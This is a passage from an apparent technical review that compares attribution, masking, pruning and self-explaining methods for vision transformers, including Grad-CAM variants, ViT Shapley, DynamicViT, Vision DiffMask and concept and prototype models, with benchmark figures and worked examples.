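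Wall and colleagues tried these options on a ViT-B/16 and a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. Twelve layers, six tensors and two kinds of gradient, plus the raw attention of each layer, give 156 maps, not counting the different ways to combine heads. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the last layer. A single photograph can't show which variant is most faithful, and Wall and colleagues don't recommend one.

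*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) compares two variants of Grad-CAM. In its deletion test on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, a random order gave an area under the curve of 0.847, where lower is better. Grad-CAM on the last layer's F1 did clearly better, at 0.681, but Grad-CAM on the attention weights was barely better than random, at 0.835. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, both variants did worse than random in the insertion test. Two papers could therefore test different variants of "Grad-CAM" on the same model and X-rays and disagree about whether it works.

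### What 175 papers reported

In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open repository of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings, and the journal IEEE Access. They screened these by hand, and the remaining 175 papers fall into five groups according to the basis they give for the method.

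| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers |
|---|---|
| only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods made for CNNs | 101 |
| a justification, or a ViT-specific adaptation that the paper follows | 26 |
| a ViT-specific work, without saying that the paper uses its method | 18 |
| only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| nothing | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 describe their own adaptation and the other 13 reuse one of these. Eight of the papers that reuse an adaptation take it from ALBEF, a model that relates images to text, and three use the one that Chefer and colleagues built as a baseline for their relevance method. Nine of the 13 adaptations are not reused by any other paper in the collection. Six of the adaptations work on token features and seven on attention maps. Although the papers that describe them are the best-documented cases, five of the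 13 don't state exactly which tensor they use.

The 101 papers are good evidence that authors treat the transfer as trivial, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong, because researchers can cite only the original method and still implement a sensible version. The audit also counts Swin as a ViT. Swin's last features form a spatial map, so the original formula needs little change, and citing only the CNN paper is less of an omission. Wall and colleagues call their collection a bounded snapshot, and its filter excludes medical journals, where heat maps may matter more than in a computer vision paper.

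Of the papers, 135 use the heat maps only as illustrations. Another 23 build Grad-CAM into a larger method, for example to choose which patches to mask, and 17 use it for measurement. In these last 40 papers, an unreported choice of tensor can change the results.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients leaves fewer decisions open. With *x* for the image and *x′* for the blank baseline, the score of pixel *i* is

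$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline. A pixel with the same colour as the baseline scores zero, whatever it shows.

Covert and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients scores at both the pixels and the patch embeddings. On ViT-B the results were identical because the step from pixels to embeddings is linear, which leaves a patch's total unchanged. In the deletion test on ImageNette, Integrated Gradients ranked the patches only slightly better than chance despite its well-defined formula, scoring 0.930 against 0.951 for random order. The researchers approximated the integral with only ten samples per image, which may have worsened its result.

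### Hiding parts of the image

Masking methods treat the model as a black box. Occlusion, in its simplest form (leave-one-out), removes one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. RISE removes many random patches at once and scores each patch by the average class score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) groups pixels into segments and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to masked images closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the segments' scores.

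Shapley values average a patch's effect over every possible set of other patches. With *d* patches and $v(s)$ for the class score when only the patches in set *s* are visible, patch *i* receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1}\left(v(s \cup \{i\}) - v(s)\right)$$

Suppose a photograph of an elephant is divided into three patches. Patches p1 and p2 each show enough of the animal to recognise it, and p3 shows grass. The model's score for "elephant" is 0 with neither p1 nor p2, 0.8 with one of them and 0.9 with both. Including p3 does not change the score.

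| Method | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Leave-one-out makes the elephant look unimportant because when either of its patches is removed, the other keeps the score high. RISE ranks the patches correctly but gives the grass a high score, since the elephant is often visible in the masked images that show the grass. Only the Shapley values both add up to the full score of 0.9 and give the grass zero.

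Shapley values are slow to compute because 196 patches form about 10⁵⁹ sets. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of these sets. It fits a linear formula much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. Covert and colleagues found that this took between 30 minutes and two hours per image on a ViT, even with a faster sampling scheme.

### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues reduce that cost by training a network to predict the Shapley values. Their method, ViT Shapley, has three steps.

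The first is a way to remove a patch. A CNN needs a pixel value at every position, but attention works with any number of tokens. Before the softmax, the method sets the scores of all removed patches to a very large negative number in every layer. In the two-patch model, the class token's attention row in the last layer is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for itself, p1 and p2. Removing p2 changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the row the model would compute without p2. Deleting the weight after the softmax would instead leave (0.2, 0.2, 0), which sums to only 0.4 and shrinks the head's output.

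In the second step, Covert and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called the surrogate, to handle missing patches. They remove a random number of patches from each image and train the surrogate to reproduce the original classifier's prediction for the complete image. A perfectly trained surrogate would output the average of the original classifier's predictions over all images that share the visible patches.

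In the third step, another ViT, the explainer, learns to output one value per patch and class. For a random set *s* of visible patches, the training penalises the squared error

$$\left(v(s) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in s}\hat{\phi}_i\right)^2$$

where *v* now comes from the surrogate. The sets follow a particular distribution, and a correction makes all the values add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing)$. Under these conditions the exact Shapley values minimise the expected error, so the explainer can learn them without ever seeing a correct example. Covert and colleagues also prove that the average distance from the true values is at most $\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − 1), about 5.9 for 196 patches. Nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$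 for a real model, so the theorem justifies the training but can't certify a given map.

*Learning to Explain* (2023) describes another learned explainer, LTX, for both ViTs and CNNs. Its ViT version gives each of the 196 patches a score between 0 and 1, then enlarges the map of scores to the size of the image. Unlike Shapley values, which can be negative, these scores can't show that a patch is evidence against the class.

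### Results and running times

Covert and colleagues compared their method with ten others on ViT-B. The table shows a selection. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The times are for explaining all ten ImageNette classes for one image.

| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, deletion | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | – |
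| Grad-CAM (F1) | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.681 | 276 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.796 | 1,237 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.692 | 11 |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.551 | 1,551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.694 | 810 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.573 | 8,213 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.307 | 10 |

ViT Shapley did best throughout, with its largest lead on the X-rays. It did so too on ViTs of three other sizes.

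The methods differed even more when Covert and colleagues tested explanations for classes other than the correct one. Inserting the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest for such a class gave an average of 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE, 0.005 for random order and 0.004 for the relevance method. In the deletion test, the relevance method did worse than random order (0.022 against 0.005), because removing the patches it marked as evidence for a wrong class made that class more likely. It had probably marked the evidence for the correct class again. Surveys list this method as class-specific, but it did not usefully distinguish between classes on these images.

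Faithfulness, the third measure in Covert and colleagues' comparison, is less trustworthy. It is the correlation between the summed scores of randomly hidden sets of patches, of all sizes, and the fall in the model's output when they are hidden. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley reached 0.711, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.703 although its ranking was close to random. This is probably because hiding more patches both lowers the output and increases any sum of positive scores, so a map with the same positive score everywhere would do nearly as well. For the other classes, whose probability tends to rise as the correct object disappears, SmoothGrad fell to −0.683, as expected if this explanation is right. ViT Shapley, which can assign negative scores, stayed at 0.672.

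The insertion and deletion tests favour ViT Shapley in another way, because Covert and colleagues removed patches through the surrogate, using the same model and kind of removal that their explainer had trained on. RISE and leave-one-out computed their scores by blackening pixels. To check this, Covert and colleagues measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained from the start on incomplete images, and ViT Shapley still performed better. When they explained a classifier that had trained with random masking, ViT Shapley's lead over RISE in the deletion test shrank from 0.169 to 0.057. Part of the original lead may therefore reflect how well a classifier handles missing patches.

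The explainer's values are also approximate. On 100 images, their correlation with fully computed Shapley values was nearly 0.8 for the correct class, about the same as KernelSHAP's after 120,000 runs of the model. The fully computed values scored 0.589 for deletion, so a more accurate explainer could probably improve on 0.691.

Training ViT Shapley's explainer on two graphics cards took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. At eight seconds per image, RISE could explain about 8,300 images in 19 hours. ViT Shapley is therefore a poor choice for someone with a dozen photographs. It suits a hospital that wants a map with every X-ray, provided that the classifier doesn't change, because a new classifier needs a new explainer.

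### Is a masked image a fair input?

All of these methods share a weakness with the perturbation test. The output may change because an incomplete image is unlike the images the model was trained on, rather than because of what the hidden patches showed.

Covert and colleagues tested how much the method of removing patches matters. They removed random patches in several ways, including attention masking, black pixels and patches from other photographs, and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the complete image. Some movement is correct, since a model should be less confident with less evidence, but that part is the same for every removal method. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions little. With more missing, the predictions drifted unless the classifier had been fine-tuned on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, attention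 masking and black pixels worked equally well, so fine-tuning evidently matters more than what replaces the missing patches.

This affects some methods more than others. Leave-one-out hides only half a percent of the image, well within the safe range. The version of RISE that Covert and colleagues used keeps each patch with a probability of one half, so nearly all of its masked images lack between 40 and 60% of their patches. Shapley values require patch sets of every size, down to almost empty images, and depend on fine-tuning the most.

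But fine-tuning has its own drawback, because the Shapley values then describe the surrogate instead of the original classifier. For example, the original might recognise gulls by the bird alone. During fine-tuning, the surrogate often receives only the water and is trained to predict the original's output for the whole photograph. If the original classified most photographs with such water as "gull", the surrogate learns to predict "gull" from the water. If the surrogate's score is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.6 with only the water, and 1 with the bird or with both, the Shapley values are 0.65 for the bird and 0.25 for the water. The water then gets more than a quarter of the total attribution, even though the original classifier never used it.

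Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The water carries information about what the classifier will predict, and the surrogate measures that correctly. But the map is misleading for someone who wants to know what the network uses to compute its prediction. Covert and colleagues noticed that ViT Shapley often highlights the face of a man holding a tench (a fish), or the sky around a parachute, and concluded that the model relies on such confounders. It may, but a surrogate could produce the same maps even if the classifier used only the fish or the parachute.

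Another remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked patches from all training images and trains a new classifier on the remaining patches. High accuracy is taken to mean that the ranking was poor. Several other methods beat ViT Shapley in this test. Covert and colleagues suspected that the new classifier was recognising objects by the shape of the removed area. When they retrained it without position embeddings, so that it couldn't tell where the missing patches had been, accuracy again fell fastest with ViT Shapley when few patches were removed.

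*FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) removes information more gently, by blurring. It imitates human vision, which is sharp only at the centre of gaze. The method blurs the whole photograph, restores one sharp spot, and uses gradients to move the spot to where it most improves the prediction for the target class. It repeats this several times, keeping a fading trace of earlier spots, and adds up the spots to make the attribution map. It works on both CNNs and ViTs without changes, and Panda and colleagues report that it scored best on four of five measures for a ViT-B/16.

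A blurred photograph looks more natural than one with black squares, but it still contains colours and rough shapes. If the classifier can recognise a sunset from its colours alone, blurring hardly tests their importance. Panda and colleagues also found that their maps match human gaze 14% better than those of RISE, which supports the maps' plausibility but provides little evidence of what the model used.

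### ViT-CX and AtMan, two misplaced methods

Many of the random masks in RISE cut across objects. ViT-CX, which Xie, Li, Cao and Zhang published in 2023, builds its masks from the patch embeddings, the vectors that the model computes for the patches. Each feature of these vectors forms a map when laid out on the patch grid, and ViT-CX uses such maps as masks. Patches that the model represents similarly therefore tend to appear and disappear together. ViT-CX then runs the model on the masked images and combines the masks according to their effect on the output. The amount of computation grows with the number of masks, since each needs a run of the model. Kashefi and colleagues credit ViT-CX with "significantly better faithfulness" but give no figures for this claim.

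AtMan, by Deb and colleagues, also from 2023, reduces the attention to one token in all layers, without changing the pixels, and measures how the output changes. In the two-patch model, halving p2's share before the weights are rescaled would change the class token's row from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to about (0.29, 0.29, 0.43). Suppressing p2 completely would give the same row as attention masking in ViT Shapley. AtMan can be seen as occlusion with adjustable strength, and at a moderate setting the model stays closer to its normal operation. Perturbing each patch separately takes 196 runs on a ViT-B/16. Because the method computes no gradients, it doesn't have to store the intermediate results of every layer and so needs less memory, an advantage that Deb and colleagues emphasize.

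AtMan and ViT-CX are both post-hoc methods, and ViT Shapley is closely related to them, but Kashefi and colleagues put the three in different categories. They list AtMan under other tasks, ViT-CX under inherently explainable methods, and ViT Shapley under common attribution methods.

ViT-CX is misplaced among models that explain themselves, as a comparison with *Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers* (2022) shows. That paper adds a learned token to a ViT to select the important regions, and trains the whole network on a weighted sum of a classification loss and a selection loss. The classifier and its explanation are therefore trained together, whereas ViT-CX trains nothing. Both papers use the word "causal", which may have contributed to the mix-up, but the word refers to the effect of removing regions, not to whether the explanation is part of the model.

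AtMan's place in the last branch, which covers tasks other than classification, is easier to defend because AtMan was designed for models that handle text and images together. But Kashefi and colleagues themselves call it a "modality-agnostic perturbation method", and a method that works for any kind of input also works for classifying photographs. Someone looking for masking methods would have to search three of their five branches.

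AtMan is hard to classify by the structure criterion, which separates methods by whether they change how the model computes its predictions. AtMan alters attention in every run, ViT Shapley does so when it removes a patch, and EViT interferes with the flow of tokens. However, EViT's altered computation produces the label that the user receives, while AtMan and ViT Shapley alter the computation only to study it and leave the original prediction in place. The criterion therefore sorts these methods correctly if it is applied to the model that delivers the prediction. The classifier that Covert and colleagues trained with random masking from the start is then a borderline case, because its training prepared it for explanation but the Shapley values still come from a separate network.

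## Removing patches as a form of explanation

RISE and ViT Shapley hide patches to find out what they contribute, without changing the classifier. Pruning methods remove patches, attention heads or weights from the model that makes the prediction, usually to save computation. Kashefi and colleagues include pruning methods in a survey of explanations for two reasons, which they don't separate: a model with fewer parts should be easier to understand, and selecting which patches a model can do without ranks those patches by importance. The second reason only applies to methods that choose patches for each image.

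### How four methods choose what to remove

*IA-RED²* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2021) adds three small scoring modules called interpreters to a trained DeiT, one before each group of four layers. Each interpreter compares every patch token with a learned "policy token" and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The model permanently discards patches that score below 0.5.

Dropping a patch is a yes-or-no decision, so ordinary gradients can't train the interpreter. Pan and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which samples selections at random and makes those with high rewards more likely. If the model keeps a share *k* of the patches, the reward is 1 − *k*² for a correct label and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. A correct label therefore gives a reward of 0.75 with half the patches and 0.94 with a quarter. Pan and colleagues then fine-tune the layers that follow the interpreter. The user sees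 a heat map of the interpreter's scores, with zeros for patches already removed.

DynamicViT (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) removes patches before layers 4, 7 and 10. A small network predicts the probability of keeping each patch from the patch's own token and the average of all remaining tokens. During training, Gumbel-Softmax draws random yes-or-no decisions in a form that gradients can pass through, so this network and the classifier train together. The training objective rewards accuracy, closeness to the original model and keeping a set share of patches. After training, the model keeps a fixed number of patches at each stage. At a keep rate of 0.7 per stage, 137, then 96, then 67 of the 196 patches remain. The user sees the photograph with the removed patches masked out.

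EViT scores patches by the class token's attention to them, averaged over the heads, so it needs no separate scorer. In *Not All Patches are What You Need*, Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022) trained the model from scratch with this selection in layers 4, 7 and 10. Each of these layers removes the low-scoring tokens between its attention and feed-forward steps and replaces them with one fused token, which is their sum weighted by attention. The user sees the same kind of masked photograph as with DynamicViT.

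X-Pruner (Yu and Xiang, 2023) removes parts of the network. It learns a mask that estimates how much each unit contributes to predicting a particular class, then deletes the units with the lowest values. *A survey on efficient vision transformers* (2023) describes the units as attention units. Such a mask can't show where anything is in a photograph, so the heat maps that Kashefi and colleagues credit to X-Pruner also need an attribution method. The case for calling X-Pruner an explanation method depends mostly on the idea that smaller models are easier to understand.

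### What pruning cost on DeiT-S

Most of these papers tested DeiT-S, a small DeiT with 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The figures below date from 2021 to 2023 and are of historical interest. They come from Kashefi and colleagues, except for the computation saved by IA-RED². That figure is calculated from the roughly 2.9 billion operations that Pan and colleagues report, compared with 4.6 billion for the full model.

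| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | Computation saved | Gain in images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-RED² | 0.7 | about 37% | 46% |
| DynamicViT | 0.5 | 37% | 54% |
| EViT | 0.3 | 35% | 50% |
| X-Pruner | 1.09 | 47.9% | – |
| Patch Slimming | 0.3 | 47.8% | 43% |
| HVT | 1.8 | 47.8% | – |

The losses look small, but random removal also lowers accuracy only slightly. When Pan and colleagues removed 30% of the patches at random and retrained the model, it reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for IA-RED². Rao and colleagues got 77.5% with random removal and 79.3% with DynamicViT. On video clips, random removal did better than IA-RED², with an error rate of 34.3% against 35.3%. Pan and colleagues suspect that video is so repetitive that it hardly matters which patches are removed.

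Pan and colleagues also ran the segmentation test. IA-RED² overlapped with human outlines better than raw attention did (49.4 against 46.4 mIoU) and better than Grad-CAM (41.3). But the raw attention came from DeiT's second layer. Attention from the third layer had higher pixel accuracy than IA-RED² (71.9% against 70.4%), although its mIoU was lower. The comparison did not include rollout or the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues.

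### The argument from accuracy

The papers on DynamicViT and EViT present masked photographs as evidence of interpretability. The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The model keeps its accuracy without the removed patches.
2. So those patches did not matter to the prediction.
3. Whatever did matter must be among the patches that remain.
4. So the remaining patches explain the decision.

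The first premise relies on a net loss of 0.5 points, but many individual predictions may have changed in both directions. The figure also comes from a retrained model. When Liang and colleagues removed half the tokens at each stage from an already trained DeiT-S, accuracy fell to 73.8%. A model trained with the same removal, without merging the rejected tokens, reached 78.4%, so most of the tokens' apparent irrelevance was a result of training. With a keep rate of 0.7 and 600 epochs of training instead of 300, EViT reached 81.0%, which is above the unpruned model, but this does not show that the removed patches were harmful.

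A removed patch may still contain evidence for the label if other patches contain the same evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two identical elephants, and either is enough for the label. IA-RED²'s reward is higher when fewer patches are kept, so it favours dropping one elephant. If it drops the one on the right, the mask presents the left elephant as the whole reason for the label and the right one as irrelevant, although the opposite mask would have worked just as well. Shapley values would divide the credit between the two elephants.

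Photographs also contain many smaller duplicates, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, measured how predictions change when only 10% of the patch tokens remain. They had to keep the tokens in square blocks, because keeping scattered ones generally changed the prediction too little. If a model can usually predict well from a random scattering of patches, its success with a chosen set is only weak evidence that the set was well chosen.

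A patch can also affect the output before it is removed. In the two-patch model used earlier, the class token takes in a lot of p1 in layer 1. If a pruning method drops p1 before layer 2, the mask shows only p2, but by rollout's calculation p1 still makes up 0.21 of the final class token, compared with 0.285 without pruning. DynamicViT lets all 196 patches exchange information for three layers before it removes any. EViT makes its first cut after the attention step of layer 4, so the class token has just attended to the patches being removed, and the merged token carries some of their content further. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that early removal is possible partly because other tokens have already "seen" the discarded ones.

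The experiments of Wyatt and colleagues offer the closest evidence of how much this matters in practice, since no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored the masks of IA-RED², DynamicViT or EViT directly for faithfulness. Wyatt and colleagues removed tokens at the input and after three, six and nine layers, with 1,000 random selections per image. They defined a token's impact as the average probability of the predicted class when the token stayed, minus the average when it was removed. In seven of eight models, the impact rankings at different depths agreed well, with mean rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.91. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, keeping the quarter of the tokens with the most impact at the input preserved about 98% of predictions at every depth.

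The agreement between rankings supports using pruning masks as explanations, because late removal should have produced a different ranking if early layers had moved the important content to other positions. But it doesn't show how much content had already moved. The classifiers in this experiment also used the average of the remaining patch tokens along with the class token, so removing a patch late changed their input directly. Content movement may be a bigger problem in a standard ViT, where the classifier uses only the class token.

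SigLIP 2, which learns from images and captions and has no class token or registers, was the exception among the eight models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.28. Like the models that Darcet and colleagues studied, it stores information about the whole image in a few background patches. When Wyatt and colleagues protected the five tokens with the largest norms from removal, predictions became more stable, and the impact of removing patches outside the object's bounding box fell by up to 62%. They therefore recommend that pruning methods keep such tokens. This is sensible for accuracy, but it would make the mask a worse explanation, because a background patch, such as a piece of blank wall, would appear to be part of the reason for the prediction.

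The third and fourth steps assume that a patch remains because it mattered. But DynamicViT keeps 67 patches at the end whatever the picture shows. If a gull covers 20 of them, the other 47 remain only because the number is fixed. Rao and colleagues also found that, averaged over the ImageNet validation images, patches near the centre are kept most often, which they consider reasonable because most objects are there. But a scorer that has learned to favour the centre may keep a central patch in a photograph where it contributes nothing.

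DynamicViT's scorer must respond to content, not only position, because a version that chose patches without using the image reached only 73.4%, worse than random removal. The scorer could still favour the centre when the content doesn't settle which patches to remove, and that would improve its results on the usual localisation tests. Photographs with the object near the edge would be a better test.

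### What a pruned model cannot use

Pan and colleagues call IA-RED² "inherently interpretable", and *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, repeats the description. A good argument for it, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that a token dropped by a pruned model at layer 4 can't pass information directly to later layers. No experiment is needed to confirm this, whereas a low score on an ordinary heat map is an estimate that may be wrong.

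This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the layers after the point where patches are removed, and it does not show whether the model used the patches that stayed. Covering the whole classifier requires removing patches at the input. Pan and colleagues did this for video, where their selection did worse than chance.

Even then, the scorer has looked at every patch, and its choice of which to keep can carry information. If it kept the left half of the picture for cats and the right half for dogs, the classifier could predict the class from the positions alone. The guarantee doesn't exclude this, though there is no evidence that any of these methods does it.

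The guarantee also applies only to the pruned model. That is enough for someone who uses that model, but it helps explain the original DeiT only if the weights stayed the same. Pan and colleagues write that IA-RED² doesn't need fine-tuning and that their main results don't include it. However, their training description includes fine-tuning, and the main results apparently do too, since DeiT-B scores 80.9% there but 80.3% in a separate experiment with its original layers frozen.

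### Do smaller models have simpler reasons?

The other reason for counting pruning as explanation is that a sparse network should be easier to follow. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* by removing 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of internal nodes that reproduced the model's decision about that class when all other nodes were replaced with average values. Circuits in the unpruned model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. After pruning with Wanda, the main method tested, they were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, although the weights had become more modular. This isn't a direct test of X-Pruner, which removes whole units rather than single weights, but it does mean that anyone who claims X-Pruner makes a network easier to follow needs to show evidence.

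*Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI for vehicles, reports the opposite for heat maps. When the researchers removed the highlighted pixels, pruned models lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones, which they take to mean that pruning makes the maps more faithful. Zhang saw a similar improvement in the deletion test but found that pruned models also lose confidence faster when pixels are removed in random order. A steeper curve may therefore show a more fragile model, so it is weak evidence for better explanations unless each model is also compared against random removal.

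Pruning can also be used just to explain a model, with no need to use the pruned version afterwards. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) cuts connections between the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of a ViT to isolate the ones needed for a class. It then tests whether the model still classifies correctly with only those connections, using random cuts as the lower bound.

### Vision DiffMask

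Vision DiffMask explains a trained ViT by masking patches of its input. Kashefi and colleagues list it as an explicitly explainable pruning method, but it leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses 14 small networks, called gates, that read the patch embeddings and the tokens of every layer. Each gate gives every patch a value between 0 and 1, and a patch's mask value is the product of its 14 gate values, so a single gate can remove a patch by giving it a 0. The method then runs the classifier on the masked input, in which a learned vector replaces whatever the mask removes.

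The gates train to keep as few patches as possible while the output stays close to the original:

$$\min\; \text{patches kept} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \le m$$

Here *y* and *ŷ* are the class probabilities for the complete and the masked image, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and *m* is the permitted difference. This avoids two problems of the methods above. The method doesn't retrain the original model, so the prediction for the masked image comes from the model being explained. The target is the model's own output, so the mask can also explain a mistake, whereas IA-RED²'s reward favours selections that correct it.

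Redundancy remains a problem, as in the method's own test, where a ViT learns to count the red squares in a grid of nine coloured squares. The red squares are enough to find the answer, but so are the others, since their number can be subtracted from nine. The paper treats either set as faithful and shows examples in which only Vision DiffMask consistently finds one. But the mask can't show which set the model counts. If the model treated the learned replacement vector as red, the method could replace every red square without changing the count. The mask would then highlight the other squares, even if the model counted only the red ones.

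Because Vision DiffMask preserves all the class probabilities, it gives one mask for the elephant and the zebra together. Its results in the perturbation test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were mixed. It scored 21.8 against the relevance method's 17.1 in the negative test, and 12.9 against 9.8 in the positive test. The complaint about missing quantitative tests therefore doesn't apply to Vision DiffMask, or to IA-RED², which was evaluated with the segmentation test.

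Vision DiffMask also saves no computation, because the complete image must pass through the classifier before the gates can be computed. It is a post-hoc masking method and belongs in the same category as ViT Shapley. The general warnings about retraining in pruning methods do not apply to it, because the classifier is not retrained.

### Methods that might explain something

Kashefi and colleagues call two further methods possibly explainable. Patch Slimming identifies the most informative patches in the last layer and works backwards to decide which ones the earlier layers need. HVT shortens the token sequence in stages by pooling and makes its prediction without a class token.

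The label describes a hope that the method will aid explanation. For HVT, Kashefi and colleagues see only "an opportunity to explore" its effect on explainability. The hope is more reasonable for Patch Slimming, which selects patches that someone could display and test. HVT has no such selection to show because pooling combines tokens without judging which of them matter. The label "implicitly explainable" has more support only because the DynamicViT and EViT papers include pictures. "Untested" would be a more accurate label for all four methods.

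## Transformers built or trained to explain themselves

Pruning a patch guarantees only that the patch passes nothing directly to later layers. Intrinsic models are meant to go further by showing the user the quantities they use to compute the answer. Papers use labels such as "inherently explainable" and "self-explaining" loosely, so a test for whether a model fits them is useful.

### A test for intrinsic explanation

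A transformer counts as self-explaining if it computes its prediction through the quantity it shows as the explanation. A heat map drawn afterwards doesn't meet this criterion, however accurate it is, because the model would return the same label without it. The attention weights of an ordinary ViT do meet it, but so much else contributes to the class score that meeting it means little unless one also knows what the explanation leaves out.

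Kashefi and colleagues list four methods as inherently explainable, but only ViT-NeT clearly fits that description. ViT-CX explains an already trained classifier by masking its input. R-Cut, which Niu and colleagues published in 2023, has two modules. One extracts class-specific information from the intermediate layers, and the other breaks the features down by position, texture and colour. Together they produce a dense map for the chosen class. As described, neither module changes the classifier or contributes to its score, so R-Cut is a post-hoc method. Ma and colleagues measure how patches interact and use the result to limit how far each patch can attend. This changes the model, but the interactions show how information moves, not why the model chose a particular class.

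### Concepts

ConceptTransformer is a classifier that explains its own class scores, although Kashefi and colleagues put it under tasks other than classification. In *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) built it around a list of concepts that people named in advance, such as "orange bill" or "webbed feet".

Each concept has a learned vector. Every patch token compares itself with all the concepts and receives attention weights over them, so here the patches attend to concepts and not to each other. The model then pools the results over the patches and applies a linear layer. With $\bar{a}_c$ for the average attention to concept *c*, $v_c$ for its value vector and $w_k$ for the weights of class *k*, the class score is

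$$y_k = \sum_c \bar{a}_c\,(w_k \cdot v_c)$$

Suppose the average attention is 0.5 for "orange bill", 0.3 for "webbed feet" and 0.2 for "striped coat", and one unit of attention to each adds 4, 2 and −5 to the score for "gull". The score is then 2 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.6. At this last step, only the named concepts contribute to the score, so the design passes the test, and Rigotti and colleagues therefore call the explanations faithful by design. To make the explanations plausible as well, they train the attention to agree with human annotations of which concepts an image shows.

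Training with concept annotations is claimed to improve accuracy because the annotations can add outside knowledge. This makes comparisons with a ViT trained only on class labels unequal. The annotations are also the main practical obstacle, since somebody has to choose the concepts and label the images. Because attention weights sum to one, the model has to give weight to some of the listed concepts even when a photograph shows none of them.

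Later designs try to loosen these limits. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) extracts concepts from the images with slot attention, in which a small set of vectors compete to represent parts of the input. The model then classifies through cross-attention to those vectors. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes another concept module, which acts as a classification head and tracks scale and position.

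### Prototypes and trees

A prototype is a learned vector that stands for a typical part of a class, such as the wing of one species of bird. ProtoPNet, a 2019 design for CNNs, measures how close the patches of the final feature map are to each prototype. A linear layer then turns these closeness scores, one per prototype, into class scores. The user sees which prototypes matched and where. ViT-NeT, by Kim and colleagues, arranges prototypes in a decision tree on top of a ViT, so the explanation is a path of comparisons. In *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*, Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that the added tree makes ViT-NeT hard to apply to other transformers.

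ProtoPFormer applies ProtoPNet's idea to a ViT by matching prototypes against both the class token and the patch tokens. It uses attention rollout to filter out irrelevant patches. Rollout is normally a post-hoc map, but here it affects the prediction, because the patches it filters out can't match a prototype.

The match scores pass the test because the model really does use them, but the boxes drawn on the image to show where the matches occur may mislead. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, point out that ProtoPFormer doesn't ensure that its tokens hold only local information. If the token at the gull's wing has taken in content from the sea, the match may be with the sea. The box around the wing is therefore a guess about which part of the image produced the score.

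### One query per class

An ordinary classifier extracts one vector from the image and compares it with a different weight vector for each class. *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) introduced INTR, which reverses this. Each class has its own learned query, which extracts a separate vector from the image through cross-attention. The model then compares these vectors with one shared "presence" vector *w* and predicts the class with the highest score.

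For a single cross-attention step, the score of class *c* works out as

$$y_c = \sum_n s_n\,\alpha^{(c)}_n, \qquad s_n = w \cdot v_n$$

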